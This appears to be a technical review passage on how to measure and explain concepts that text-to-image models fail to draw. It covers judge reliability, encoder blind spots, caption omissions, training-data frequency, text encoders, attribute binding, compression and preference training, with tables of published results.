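No metric was best for every kind of prompt, and CLIPScore was never best. Metrics that measure only the look of a picture had correlations close to zero. A tester who uses a single metric may therefore find more apparent weaknesses in position or number just because the metric is less accurate on them. The pictures came from older systems, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, so the metrics' ranking may be different for current models.

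These are rank correlations, which show whether a metric puts pictures in the right order. A metric that gave every picture half its correct score would still have a perfect correlation of 1. A high correlation is therefore enough for choosing the better of two pictures, but it doesn't show that a score of 76% means 76% of the pictures are correct.

A judge's agreement with people also varies from one collection of pictures to another. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) found that VQAScore's correlation with people was 0.70 on one collection and 0.33 on another. The paper's own judge did better, but its correlation still ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns against drawing conclusions from a single subset of the data.

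Marjit and colleagues also show distorted pictures that popular judges scored highly. A judge that checks only whether a picture contains a hand will accept a hand with six fingers.

Using a larger model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *TIIF-Bench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Midjourney v7 highly on an older benchmark, while specialized vision models rated it much lower. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that judges trained on another model's labels inherit that model's biases. They trained their own judge on labels from 80 art professionals and report a rank correlation of 0.92 with experts. However, a high overall correlation doesn't show that the judge is equally reliable on all 56 features it scores.

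For language models, automatic comparison with a reference answer can be even less reliable. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), people judged how much models' answers to 62 questions differed from expert-approved answers. Automatic similarity measures explained less than 2% of the variation in these judgments.

### What an encoder can't see

The δ method compares concepts in the output of a vision encoder, so it can't detect a difference that the encoder doesn't capture. Suppose half of the birds in real pictures have open wings, and a model draws all of them with closed wings. If the encoder gives the same features for open and closed wings, every concept has the same average in the real and generated pictures. δ is then 0.5 for all of them, and the model seems to match the data perfectly.

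*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) finds such cases by searching for pairs of pictures that CLIP embeds almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 embeds quite differently (below 0.6). A benchmark built from these pairs covers nine kinds of detail that CLIP often fails to capture. These details include color, number, viewpoint, text and the direction an object faces, according to *un²CLIP* (2025).

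These pairs show that CLIP has blind spots, but they don't show that DINOv2 has fewer. The search used DINOv2 to judge whether images were different, so it can't find details that DINOv2 misses. Anyone using the DINOv2 dictionary from the Bohacek study should also run the search in reverse, for pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates. Neither search can find details that both encoders miss.

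Another way to check an encoder is to rebuild pictures from its features and see what changes. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), pictures rebuilt from DINOv2 features preserved the size and position of an airplane better than those rebuilt from CLIP features. This suggests that DINOv2 captures layout better, although the program that rebuilds the pictures can also introduce errors.

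Results can depend on the layer as well as the encoder. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) found mainly colors and simple patterns in CLIP's early layers, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes in the late layers. A dictionary trained only on a late layer may therefore lack a concept that the encoder represented in an earlier one.

The opposite error occurs when an encoder responds to how a picture looks instead of what it contains. Suppose generated fur is slightly smoother than real fur. A "fur" feature might average 5 on the real pictures and 2 on the generated ones, even if both sets contain the same number of furry animals. The difference of −3 gives a δ of 0.05, so the method would report fur as suppressed when only its texture differs.

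*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) estimated how image quality affects CLIP's accuracy at naming objects in photographs. In one set of results for a small CLIP model, blur lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, an unusual viewpoint by 10 and a partly hidden object by 8. If a generative model tends to make blurrier pictures, a detector could miss objects that are in them.

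A tester can check this by passing real photographs through the image generator's compression and expansion steps, without generating anything new. This changes the fine texture but leaves the content almost the same. If the "fur" feature also falls from 5 to 2 in these photographs, the low δ probably comes from the texture.

### Captions that leave the concept out

Comparing real pictures with pictures generated from their captions can also create a false gap. Suppose 100 real pictures contain a bird feeder, but only 30 of their captions mention it. A model that draws a feeder exactly when the caption mentions one will produce 30. It will seem to have lost 70% of the feeders, although it followed every caption.

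The tester should report results separately for the 30 pictures whose captions mention a feeder and the 70 whose captions don't. A missing feeder is a failure to follow the prompt in the first group, but in the second it shows only what the model draws by default.

Captions can also make a concept look exaggerated. If the real picture captioned "Holiday in Hawaii" shows a hotel room, a beach with palm trees is still a reasonable image for a model to generate from that caption. Enough captions like this would give palm trees a high δ.

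Longer prompts can greatly increase the share of pictures people accept, even when the short prompts name everything that matters. In the GenEval 2 paper, people accepted 73.1% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures on the original GenEval prompts and 95.3% when the prompts described the same scenes in more detail. They judged both sets of pictures against the short prompts.

### Checking the judge

The most direct way to check a judge is to run it on pictures whose content people have already agreed on. For umbrellas, a tester could collect *known positives*, which clearly show an umbrella, and *known negatives*, which don't. The negatives should include similar objects such as parasols and tents, since an easy set would overstate the judge's accuracy.

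If the judge recognizes 80 of 100 known positives and rejects all the negatives, a measured score of 76% becomes 0.76 / 0.80 = 95%. When it also accepts some negatives, the correction is

$$p = \frac{q - g}{1 - f - g}$$

A larger control set makes the correction more precise. If the judge recognizes 80 of 100 positives, its true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, so the model's success rate could be anywhere from 88% to 100%. If the judge recognizes 800 of 1,000, the range for the model's success rate narrows to about 92% to 98%.

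The control pictures should come from the generator being tested, because a judge can work well on photographs and badly on generated pictures. Including some photographs as well helps explain the judge's errors. If the judge recognizes umbrellas in photographs but misses them in generated pictures where people see them, the style or texture is probably confusing it. If it fails on both, it is a poor detector of umbrellas. When the generator seems never to produce the concept, the tester can use pictures from another generator or edit the object into the generator's own pictures.

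A second judge or encoder can show which results need checking. If a gap appears with DINOv2 but not with CLIP, either DINOv2 has picked up texture or CLIP has missed a real difference. Agreement is more reassuring, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. *FineGRAIN* warns that tests of vision-language models haven't kept up with the complexity of the scenes these models now have to judge.

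People need to check a random sample of both the pictures that passed and those that failed for each important concept. They should see the prompt but not the automatic result, and judge whether the concept is present separately from whether the picture looks good. In the GenEval 2 study, all three people agreed on 85.1% of the pictures. Disagreements may come from unclear pictures or unclear instructions, and a tester should report these cases separately instead of marking each one as a pass or a failure.

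## When the training data explain an absence

The simplest explanation for a blind spot is that the model saw too few examples of the concept. If so, models should do worse on concepts that are rarer in their training data, and adding examples of a missing concept should enable the model to generate it. Researchers can check the first prediction on existing models, but checking the second requires retraining. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* that finding out how many pictures a generator needs for a single concept would cost about $10 million, because it would mean training a series of full-sized models. Most of the evidence is therefore correlational, though some cheaper experiments do change the training data.

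### Counting concepts in captions and pictures

The founding study, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appear in five collections of captioned pictures, the largest with 400 million picture-caption pairs. A program first searched the captions for each concept, then RAM++, a network that tags pictures, searched the pictures. A pair counted only if both its caption and its picture contained the concept. For example, if 1,000 captions mention an ocarina, 400 pictures show one, and 250 pairs do both, the frequency is 250.

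They compared these frequencies with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. CLIP's accuracy at naming what a picture shows rose by roughly the same amount each time the frequency was multiplied by ten. This is a *log-linear* relation:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the concept's frequency, and $b$ is the gain from ten times as many examples. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of one CLIP architecture, ViT-B-16, after training on four of the collections:

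| Training data | No examples found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

On CC-3M, a tenfold increase in a concept's examples adds about 9 points on average. A concept with 100 examples would need 900 more to gain 9 points, another 9,000 to gain the next 9, and another 90,000 to gain 9 more. Doubling the examples would add less than 3 points at any stage.

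The relation held for different prompts and for a training set made entirely of synthetic pictures. It also held when researchers took a training set of 200 million pictures and removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures.

But a concept's own frequency is only part of the explanation. On concepts with 100 to 1,000 training examples, the same CLIP architecture scores 27.5% after training on CC-3M and 61.3% after training on LAION-400M. The concepts in the two groups differ, and the training settings may too, but a gap this large suggests that CLIP also learns about a concept from pictures of other things. On LAION-400M, concepts with no counted examples do about as well as those with one to ten. Some of the concepts with no counted examples probably do occur in the data, because Udandarao and colleagues set RAM++ to avoid false matches even if it missed real ones.

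More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and largely the same concepts were rare in each. Concept frequencies in any two of the four collections in the table had a correlation of at least 0.63. Models trained on different web data may therefore fail to represent many of the same concepts. Rarity would also help explain the large mismatches on rare concepts in Bohacek and colleagues' study of image generators.

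### How strong is the evidence for image generators?

The main result for the 24 generators is weaker because it uses an automatic score for how attractive a picture looks, so a beautiful picture of the wrong bird can score well. CLIP-based scores for how well pictures match their prompts also rose with frequency, but the trend in existing human ratings was inconsistent.

Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran a small study in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated pictures of 360 public figures and six people compared them with reference photographs. Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency. The researchers also checked whether the real photographs most similar to a generated picture showed the right concept. When they used only the closest photograph, the success rate was 8 to 13 points lower for the 25 rarest concepts than for the 25 most common. Rarity may not fully explain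 the gap, since many rare concepts on their list are bird species or aircraft models that are hard to tell apart.

The experiments by Verma and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing concepts of the same kind. They chose sets of 400 people or art styles with very different frequencies and generated 1,000 pictures for each person or style. They then measured how closely these matched the training pictures, and used an algorithm to find the frequency at which the match improved sharply:

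| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art | Modern art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The paper concludes that models can't imitate concepts with fewer than 200 training images, but three of its own thresholds are below 200. The thresholds also don't prove that learning is sudden, because an algorithm that detects changes in an average can divide a steady rise into steps.

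### Four faults in the data

A tester who finds too few useful examples of a concept needs to know why, because the possible faults call for different repairs.

| Fault | How to recognize it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is rare | Few pictures show it and few captions mention it | Find or make more examples |
| Captions omit it | Many pictures show it but few captions mention it | Rewrite the captions |
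| It occurs only in fixed combinations | It is common, but nearly always with the same things | Add examples in other settings |
| Filtering removed it | It is much rarer after filtering than before | Change the filter |

Captions often describe pictures poorly. Udandarao and colleagues found that the picture and caption shared none of the listed concepts in 36% of the pairs in YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, and in 5% of those in LAION-400M. These figures understate the problem, since a caption that mentions a shoe but not its shadow still shares one concept with the picture. A model may learn to draw the shadow from such pairs without learning which word refers to it. The shadow would then appear by default, but users might not be able to add or remove it with a prompt.

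Captions can also name something the picture doesn't show. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only 60% of the pictures contained the person or art style named in their captions. Counting names in captions would therefore overstate how many useful examples a model had.

To study combinations, Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often two concepts occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

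$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2) = \log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

Suppose 1% of a million captions mention an umbrella and 2% mention snow. If the two were independent, about 200 captions would mention both. If only 20 do, the pair's PMI is ln(20/200) ≈ −2.3, even though neither concept is rare. Set-difference coverage lists the pairs that never occur in the training data, and PMI also identifies pairs that occur less often than expected.

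Qu and Xie tested CLIP on 200,000 generated pictures, each containing an object for CLIP to name and at least one other thing. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures with the most unusual pairs than for the 5% with the most typical ones. Larger versions of CLIP barely reduced this gap. The image generator, FLUX.1-dev, might have drawn unusual pairs less clearly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs, and the gap was still 10 points. These results are about recognition, so they don't directly show that an image generator would fail to draw the unusual pairs.

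Filtering can remove a concept deliberately or by accident. CC-3M's captions contain no proper nouns, so a model trained only on that dataset has no names to connect with famous faces. LAION-400M excludes image-caption pairs that CLIP scored as poor matches. If CLIP is bad at recognizing a concept, this kind of filter could discard correctly captioned examples of it, and models trained on the remaining data could end up with the same weakness.

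### Removing and adding concepts in image models

The clearest removal experiment is by Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*. They filtered paintings, drawings and similar art out of a collection of photographs, then trained an image generator from scratch on the remaining 9.1 million pictures. They used a text encoder trained only on text to avoid bringing in visual knowledge of art. They then fine-tuned the generator on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists.

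The effect of the missing art is visible in tests with StyleAligned, a method for transferring a style to new pictures. Its pictures had a style-similarity score of 0.47 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a great deal of art, but only 0.22 with the art-free model. Fine-tuning on the paintings raised the art-free model's score to 0.34. People preferred the fine-tuned model's style in 76% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name, but in only 31.5% of comparisons with StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion. The paper's claim that the model is on par with those trained on art is therefore true only for some comparisons.

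The filter may also have missed some art. In a sample of 10,000 filtered pictures, the researchers found no paintings, but 71 pictures contained other artwork, such as sculptures and logos. By the rule of three, up to about 2,700 paintings could remain in the full set. These are unlikely to include many by any one artist, so the experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn a style from a few added examples, even if its original training data contained almost none of it.

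These few dozen paintings don't contradict the thresholds of 100 or more that Verma and colleagues found, because fine-tuning repeats the same paintings, whereas in ordinary training they are scattered among billions of other pictures. A later version of the work, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), tested the thresholds by training models on new concepts with different numbers of pictures. The results were within about 10% of the original estimates, which makes it more likely that frequency itself causes the improvement.

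The variety of the training examples matters too. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) reports fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on pictures of castles, mountains and arenas. Some training sets contained many similar pictures of a single landmark, such as Neuschwanstein Castle. Training on these sets could make the concept crowd out others when a prompt asked for several things. If a prompt asks for a cup and a castle and the cup is missing, the fault may be in the castle data, and adding more pictures of cups may not fix it.

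### Writing examples for missing features

For language models, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, turned coverage into a way of repairing training data. Their method starts with a small *seed* dataset and a larger *anchor* dataset that represents the task. A sparse autoencoder finds the features active in each, and a language model judges which features are relevant to the task. A feature is active in a text if its highest activation on any token exceeds a threshold. *Feature activation coverage* is

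$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F(Q)|}{|F(P)|}$$

where $F(P)$ is the set of relevant features active in the anchor data and $F(Q)$ is the set active in the data under test. As written, the ratio could exceed 1 if the tested data activated relevant features that the anchor data lack, so $F(Q)$ should include only features that are also in $F(P)$. If the anchor data activate 200 relevant features and the seed data activate 80 of them, coverage is 40% and 120 features are missing.

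The method fills each gap as follows:

1. A language model writes several texts that fit the missing feature's description.
2. The autoencoder identifies one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
3. The language model sees both as examples and writes more texts.
4. The program keeps those that activate the feature most strongly.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the new texts and compared the results with those from seven other methods of generating training data, including Alpaca, Magpie and SynAlign.

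| Task | Baseline | Full human-made dataset | Best of the seven other methods | Coverage-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests | 39.0 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Judging answers (reward modeling) | 62.9 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Steering behavior, first test | 16.7 | 28.0 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering behavior, second test | −2.0 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Following instructions | 1.8 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 20.3 |

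The measure for toxicity is the area under the precision-recall curve, and for reward modeling it is accuracy. The steering score is the difference in accuracy when researchers push the model's activations in opposite directions. The instruction-following score is the length-adjusted percentage of wins against GPT-4 Turbo, which also acts as the judge.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the setup. In a separate comparison of model families, Llama 3.1 8B also started at 39.0% on toxicity but reached only 49.1%, whereas SynAlign reached 58.8% in the main comparison.

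Across datasets, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with toxicity performance. A better test of cause and effect varied the share of missing features that the new texts covered, from 30% to 100%. Performance rose at each step, even when the number of new texts stayed at 200. Adding more texts at a given level of coverage helped much less, so the benefit came mainly from covering more features.

Features from one model can also help another. Qwen2 7B improved more when the missing features came from Llama's autoencoder than from its own. But the method can't fill a gap that the anchor data also have, or one for which the autoencoder has no feature. Based on early results in mathematics and programming, Li and colleagues also caution that features from a single layer may be too limited for complex reasoning.

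### Common concepts drawn badly

Generative models still have difficulty with many concepts that are common in their training data. Hands appear in a large share of photographs of people, yet image generators still get them wrong. Verma and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew one celebrity badly even though she had 706 training pictures, well above the threshold. She was alone in only six of them, so the model may have had trouble learning which face belonged to her name. Politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities with a similar number of pictures overall, which may explain why the threshold for politicians was lower.

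A word's high count can also combine several concepts. Pictures of wristwatches add to the count for "watch" but don't help a model learn what watching a bird looks like. Udandarao and colleagues noticed that CLIP's accuracy sometimes fell for the most common words, which included ambiguous ones such as "watch" and "bear".

Sometimes the data are sufficient but training stops too early. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a small diffusion model learned to draw a specified number of circles. It drew the right number 14% of the time after 30,000 training steps, 95% after 120,000 and 100% after about 200,000, on the same data. The training loss, which developers usually watch to see whether a model is still learning, stayed at about 0.017 throughout. A tester who examined the model at 30,000 steps could easily have blamed the data for its errors.

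### Rare concepts drawn well

Some apparent exceptions are counting errors. Stable Diffusion drew the actress Thandiwe Newton well even though Verma and colleagues had found only 172 pictures of her. A search for "Thandie Newton", the other spelling of her name, found 12,177 more.

Other cases suggest that models can recombine concepts they have learned, as when Park and colleagues' small diffusion model learned to draw small blue circles with none in its training data. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP for this ability in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They selected real photographs and captions whose objects had all appeared in the training data, but never all together. Given a caption, CLIP found the matching photograph about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones.

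Performance on new combinations depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For objects with 100 and 10,000 examples, the mean is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000. Adding 900 examples of the rarer object raises the mean to about 3,160, while adding 900 of the common one raises it to about 1,040. A developer who wants a model to handle new combinations should therefore start by adding examples of the rarest objects, and doesn't need examples of every pair.

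This seems to conflict with Qu and Xie's finding that unusual pairs reduce accuracy, but the tests differ. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right photograph was among the top ten results, whereas Qu and Xie required CLIP to rank the right object first. A combination of three or more objects could also count as new even if CLIP had seen every pair within it. CLIP can probably recombine familiar objects well enough to find a matching photograph but still makes more mistakes when the pairing is unusual.

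Varied training data seems to help models recombine concepts. According to *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), vision models trained from scratch on diverse combinations of concepts learn to represent each concept separately and additively, so "red" contributes much the same thing whatever object it describes. Large pretrained models had this structure only partly, to a degree that varied between pairs of concepts.

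Training a model on particular unusual pairs may not have the same effect. When Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, the accuracy gap on new photographs of that kind fell from 10 points to 1. On the generated pictures, the fine-tuned model did hardly better than a version fine-tuned on unedited photographs. A developer who adds data to fix a blind spot should therefore test the new model on pictures from a different source.

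## When the model's design or training explains an absence

A concept can be common and well captioned in the training data and still be missing from the output. The model can lose it in the text encoder, in the generator that removes the noise, in the compression of the picture, or during later training on people's preferences. To find out which stage is responsible, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others the same.

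### The text encoder

"A cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat" contain the same words. If the text encoder gives both nearly the same numbers, the generator can't reliably draw the right one. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested for such losses in CLIP, which can encode a whole caption as one list of numbers, by training a language model to reconstruct captions from these lists. It recovered the exact caption 13.2% of the time for a small version of CLIP and 28.5% for a larger one, but 92.9% for an encoder they had trained for the purpose. Across four encoders of CLIP's type, the average recovery rate was 34% for captions where word order mattered little and 15.8% where it mattered more.

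Some of these errors came from the reconstruction, which tended to add details to simple captions, such as turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". Many generators also receive separate numbers for each token, which may preserve more than the summary does.

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) explains why the loss is hard to avoid. An encoder like CLIP has to give similar numbers to reordered versions of a caption, but "a red cube and a blue ball" is also a reordering of "a blue cube and a red ball".

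Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, isolated the encoder by retraining. They trained the same generator on the same 46 million captioned pictures and changed only the text encoder. These are some of the scores, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Text encoder | All prompts | Scenes | Counting | Comparisons | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
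| CLIP | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.529 | 0.522 | 0.480 |
| T5-XXL | 0.741 | 0.809 | 0.677 | 0.717 | 0.599 |
| Mistral 7B, last layer | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.576 | 0.556 | 0.524 |
| Mistral 7B, average of all layers | 0.769 | 0.837 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.630 |
| bge-Gemma2, average of all layers | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.712 |

Replacing CLIP with the best encoder raised the score for comparisons by 0.25 but the score for scenes by only 0.12. The two Mistral rows use the same encoder, so the last layer alone must have lacked information that the other layers contained. CLIP's low scores are harder to interpret because it is much smaller than the other encoders and reads at most 77 tokens. The researchers had lengthened the test prompts, so CLIP may have missed the end of some of them.

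The text encoder may matter less in newer generators. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder's numbers for each word with their average over unrelated sentences that had the word in the same position. This kept the word's meaning and position but removed its connection to the rest of the prompt. For three recent transformer-based generators, the resulting pictures were usually at least as good as the normal ones in 65% or more of comparisons. These generators can apparently match adjectives to nouns without that information from the encoder.

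Two older generators that use a different design, the U-Net, almost always did worse with the altered numbers. In a smaller experiment that gave both designs the same T5 encoder, the altered numbers did at least as well in 67.6% of cases for the transformer and 26.3% for the U-Net. The U-Nets may have failed partly because the averaged numbers were unlike anything in their training. Still, the retraining experiment used a U-Net, so its results may exaggerate how much a better encoder would help a current model.

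### Attributes on the wrong object

A generator may be able to render each concept in a prompt on its own and still combine them wrongly. *Color Bind* (2025) reports that image generators are much better at giving the right color to a single object than to several. Matching each attribute to its object is called *binding*.

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators from scratch to study binding. Each picture showed two shapes, such as a red square above a blue circle. They kept the training pictures the same and varied the text encoder. Two of the encoders gave each word a fixed random list of numbers, with or without its position in the prompt.

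| Text encoder | Right colors present | Colors on the right shapes | Right arrangement | Right arrangement after adding "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, no positions | 89.9% | 41.5% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Random numbers with positions | 92.8% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 89.2% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 49.8% |

Without word positions, the generator still drew the right colors but often put them on the wrong shapes. The last column shows the results for prompts with an extra "the" before the second object. T5 mixes information about the whole sentence into the numbers that represent each word, and the generator had learned to determine the arrangement mainly from the second shape's numbers, which the extra word changed. A tester who tried only prompts with the extra "the" could wrongly conclude that the training data had too few examples of "above".

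To isolate the generator, the researchers left the prompt and encoder unchanged and disabled one small part of a trained model, an *attention head*, which controls which words influence which parts of the picture. When they blocked one head's access to the words for the arrangement, accuracy on arrangements fell from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads had a negligible effect.

This shows that a fault in the generator can make it omit a relation, but not that ordinary failures happen this way. *DifFRACT* (2026) comes closer to explaining ordinary failures by tracing how a color spreads to the wrong object. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", it found features for "red" that contributed to the cup. Amplifying such features in 80 pictures turned the blue object red in 25% of them and the surroundings red in 62.5%. A stronger test would suppress these features in pictures where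 the color had spread without amplification, and check whether the object turned blue.

It is less clear why some concepts get mixed up more than others. One possible cause is overlap between their directions in the activations, but the evidence for this comes from language models.

### Detail lost in compression

Researchers can test a model's compressor without generating any pictures. *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compressed and decompressed real pictures, then checked whether a text-recognition program could still read the words in them. At 256 by 256 pixels, the program read 93% of the words in pictures that had only been resized. After compression, it read 34% with Stable Diffusion XL's compressor, 67% with Stable Diffusion 3.5's and 76% with FLUX.1's. At 1,024 pixels, it read 93% with FLUX.1's, so the same compressor can lose small letters at one picture size and keep them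 at another.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the training data or the design mattered more. They trained four compressors, with or without 230,000 extra pictures containing text, and with each side of the picture shrunk by a factor of 16 or 8:

| Words read correctly | Ordinary data | With extra text pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk 16 times | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Shrunk 8 times | 26.0% | 27.5% |

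Compressing less added about 23 percentage points, while the extra pictures added at most 1.5. A much larger collection of text might have helped more, but recent work also points to the design. The compressor in *RoAR-VAE* (2026) was trained only on ImageNet, yet it is 16.9 percentage points more accurate on small text than FLUX.1's compressor.

### Preferences that narrow the output

Preference training can make a concept rare even when people only slightly prefer the alternative. If direct preference optimization (DPO) fits people's choices perfectly, then for two possible outputs

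$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (\text{preference odds})^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its original behavior. Suppose a model draws wooden tables 80% of the time and glass ones 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1. If 60% of people prefer the wooden table in each pair, the preference odds are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the new odds are 4 × 1.5² = 9 to 1, and glass falls to 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to about 0.4%.

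Real training only approximates this. Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without DPO isolates the effect of that training stage. Bohacek and colleagues found a closer match to real pictures after DPO rather than a loss of concepts, although a closer match can hide a loss of variety.

### Do autoregressive models leave out less?

Autoregressive image generators predict a picture piece by piece. The Infinity models start with a coarse version of the whole picture and predict finer and finer ones. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) compared two Infinity models with four diffusion models on the benchmarks T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval.

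The last two columns are for GenEval prompts that ask for two objects of different colors. The expected score is a model's success rate for drawing two objects times the square of its success rate for coloring one object. It roughly estimates how the model would score if it made no binding errors.

| Model | Type | Parameters | T2I-CompBench++ average | GenEval overall | Two colored objects, expected | Two colored objects, actual |
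|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Diffusion | 3.5 billion | 0.409 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.210 |
| PixArt-α | Diffusion | 0.6 billion | 0.364 | 0.480 | 0.324 | 0.093 |
| Flux-Dev | Diffusion | 12 billion | 0.478 | 0.652 | 0.461 | 0.470 |
| Flux-Schnell | Diffusion | 12 billion | 0.486 | 0.674 | 0.551 | 0.505 |
| Infinity-2B | Autoregressive | 2 billion | 0.471 | 0.680 | 0.550 | 0.590 |
| Infinity-8B | Autoregressive | 8 billion | 0.536 | 0.824 | 0.736 | 0.765 |

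Infinity-8B did best overall. Shahabadi and colleagues suggest that building each version of the image on a coarser one may help the model keep the whole scene consistent. We can't tell from this comparison, because the models also differ in size, text encoder, release date and training data. The two Infinity models' GenEval scores differ by 0.144, while those of Infinity-2B and Flux-Schnell, two different types of model, differ by only 0.006.

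The expected scores are also evidence against explaining the results by model type alone. SDXL and PixArt-α do far worse on two colored objects than expected from their separate skills, so they seem to have a real binding problem. The Flux models are also diffusion models, but they show little sign of it. The study is useful for choosing among these six models, but a fair comparison of the two designs would require training both on the same pictures, with the same text encoder and similar computing power.

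### Traits that identify a model

Models can differ even when they all draw what the prompt asks for. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four leading open models (HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512) and trained a classifier to tell which model had made each picture. The classifier was right 100% of the time on new prompts. People choosing between two models were right 62.6% of the time, and 71.6% when told to look at style, texture and background.

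The classifier reached 99.8% accuracy from texture alone. It also stayed above 99% after the researchers passed every picture through the same compressor, so the differences aren't just traces of each model's decoder.

HiDream's backgrounds tend to have windows and brick, FLUX.2's have warm colors, HunyuanImage's are sunlit, and Qwen-Image's are dark and green. Qwen-Image also draws larger objects. A benchmark that checks only for the requested object would miss these differences. Their cause is unknown because the four models have different developers, designs and training data, and the main experiments don't separate these factors.

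### Shared and unique blind spots

When several models trained on the same data have the same blind spot, the cause may be a shared component rather than the data. Models often share components. PixArt-α, both Flux models and both Infinity models use versions of the T5 text encoder. *VTBench* (Lin, Geng et al., 2025) points out that several autoregressive models, including Chameleon, Liquid and Anole, reuse the same image compressor. If it blurs small letters, all of these models will have trouble with them, whatever their training data. A shared judge can have the same effect. The high correlation between the two versions of Stable Diffusion could come from either their data or their design.

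A blind spot in only one model doesn't prove that the model's design caused it. Kandinsky's trouble with pans could come from its design, but its developers may also have filtered the training data differently or used a subset with fewer pans.

Separating the effect of the design from that of the data requires testing at least two designs on at least two datasets, in every combination, as Wu and colleagues did with compressors. If both designs fail on one dataset and succeed on the other, the data are the likely cause. If one design fails on both datasets, the design is the likely cause. If only one combination fails, the cause is how the design and data interact, as when a compressor needs many examples to learn small letters and the dataset has few.

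### Tracing one absence: white paper

The missing white areas on documents illustrate how to work through the possible causes, starting with the tests that take the least effort. The second column shows how far the Bohacek study went with each test.

| Test | Carried out in the Bohacek study | Proposed next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recheck the judge | In part: published examples visibly lack the white | Measure the brightness of the page directly |
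| 2. Sample more | No: one picture per caption from each model | Make 300 pictures from each of several captions |
| 3. Prompt directly | In part: captions named the white areas | Ask for "a blank sheet of white paper" in several wordings |
| 4. Count training examples | Only among 10,000 real pictures | Search the full training set's pictures and captions |
| 5. Compare models trained on the same data | Yes: all four failed | Add a model with a different design |
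| 6. Retrain with one thing changed | No | Change the data and the design separately |

Automatic judges vary greatly in quality. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.28 for CLIPScore and 0.75 for the best multimodal model. For white paper, though, a simple program can check whether the pixels are close to maximum brightness. The tester should also pass real white documents through each model's compressor. If they come out gray, the compressor is causing the error. If they come out white but the dictionary's feature for white areas no longer activates, the error is in the judge.

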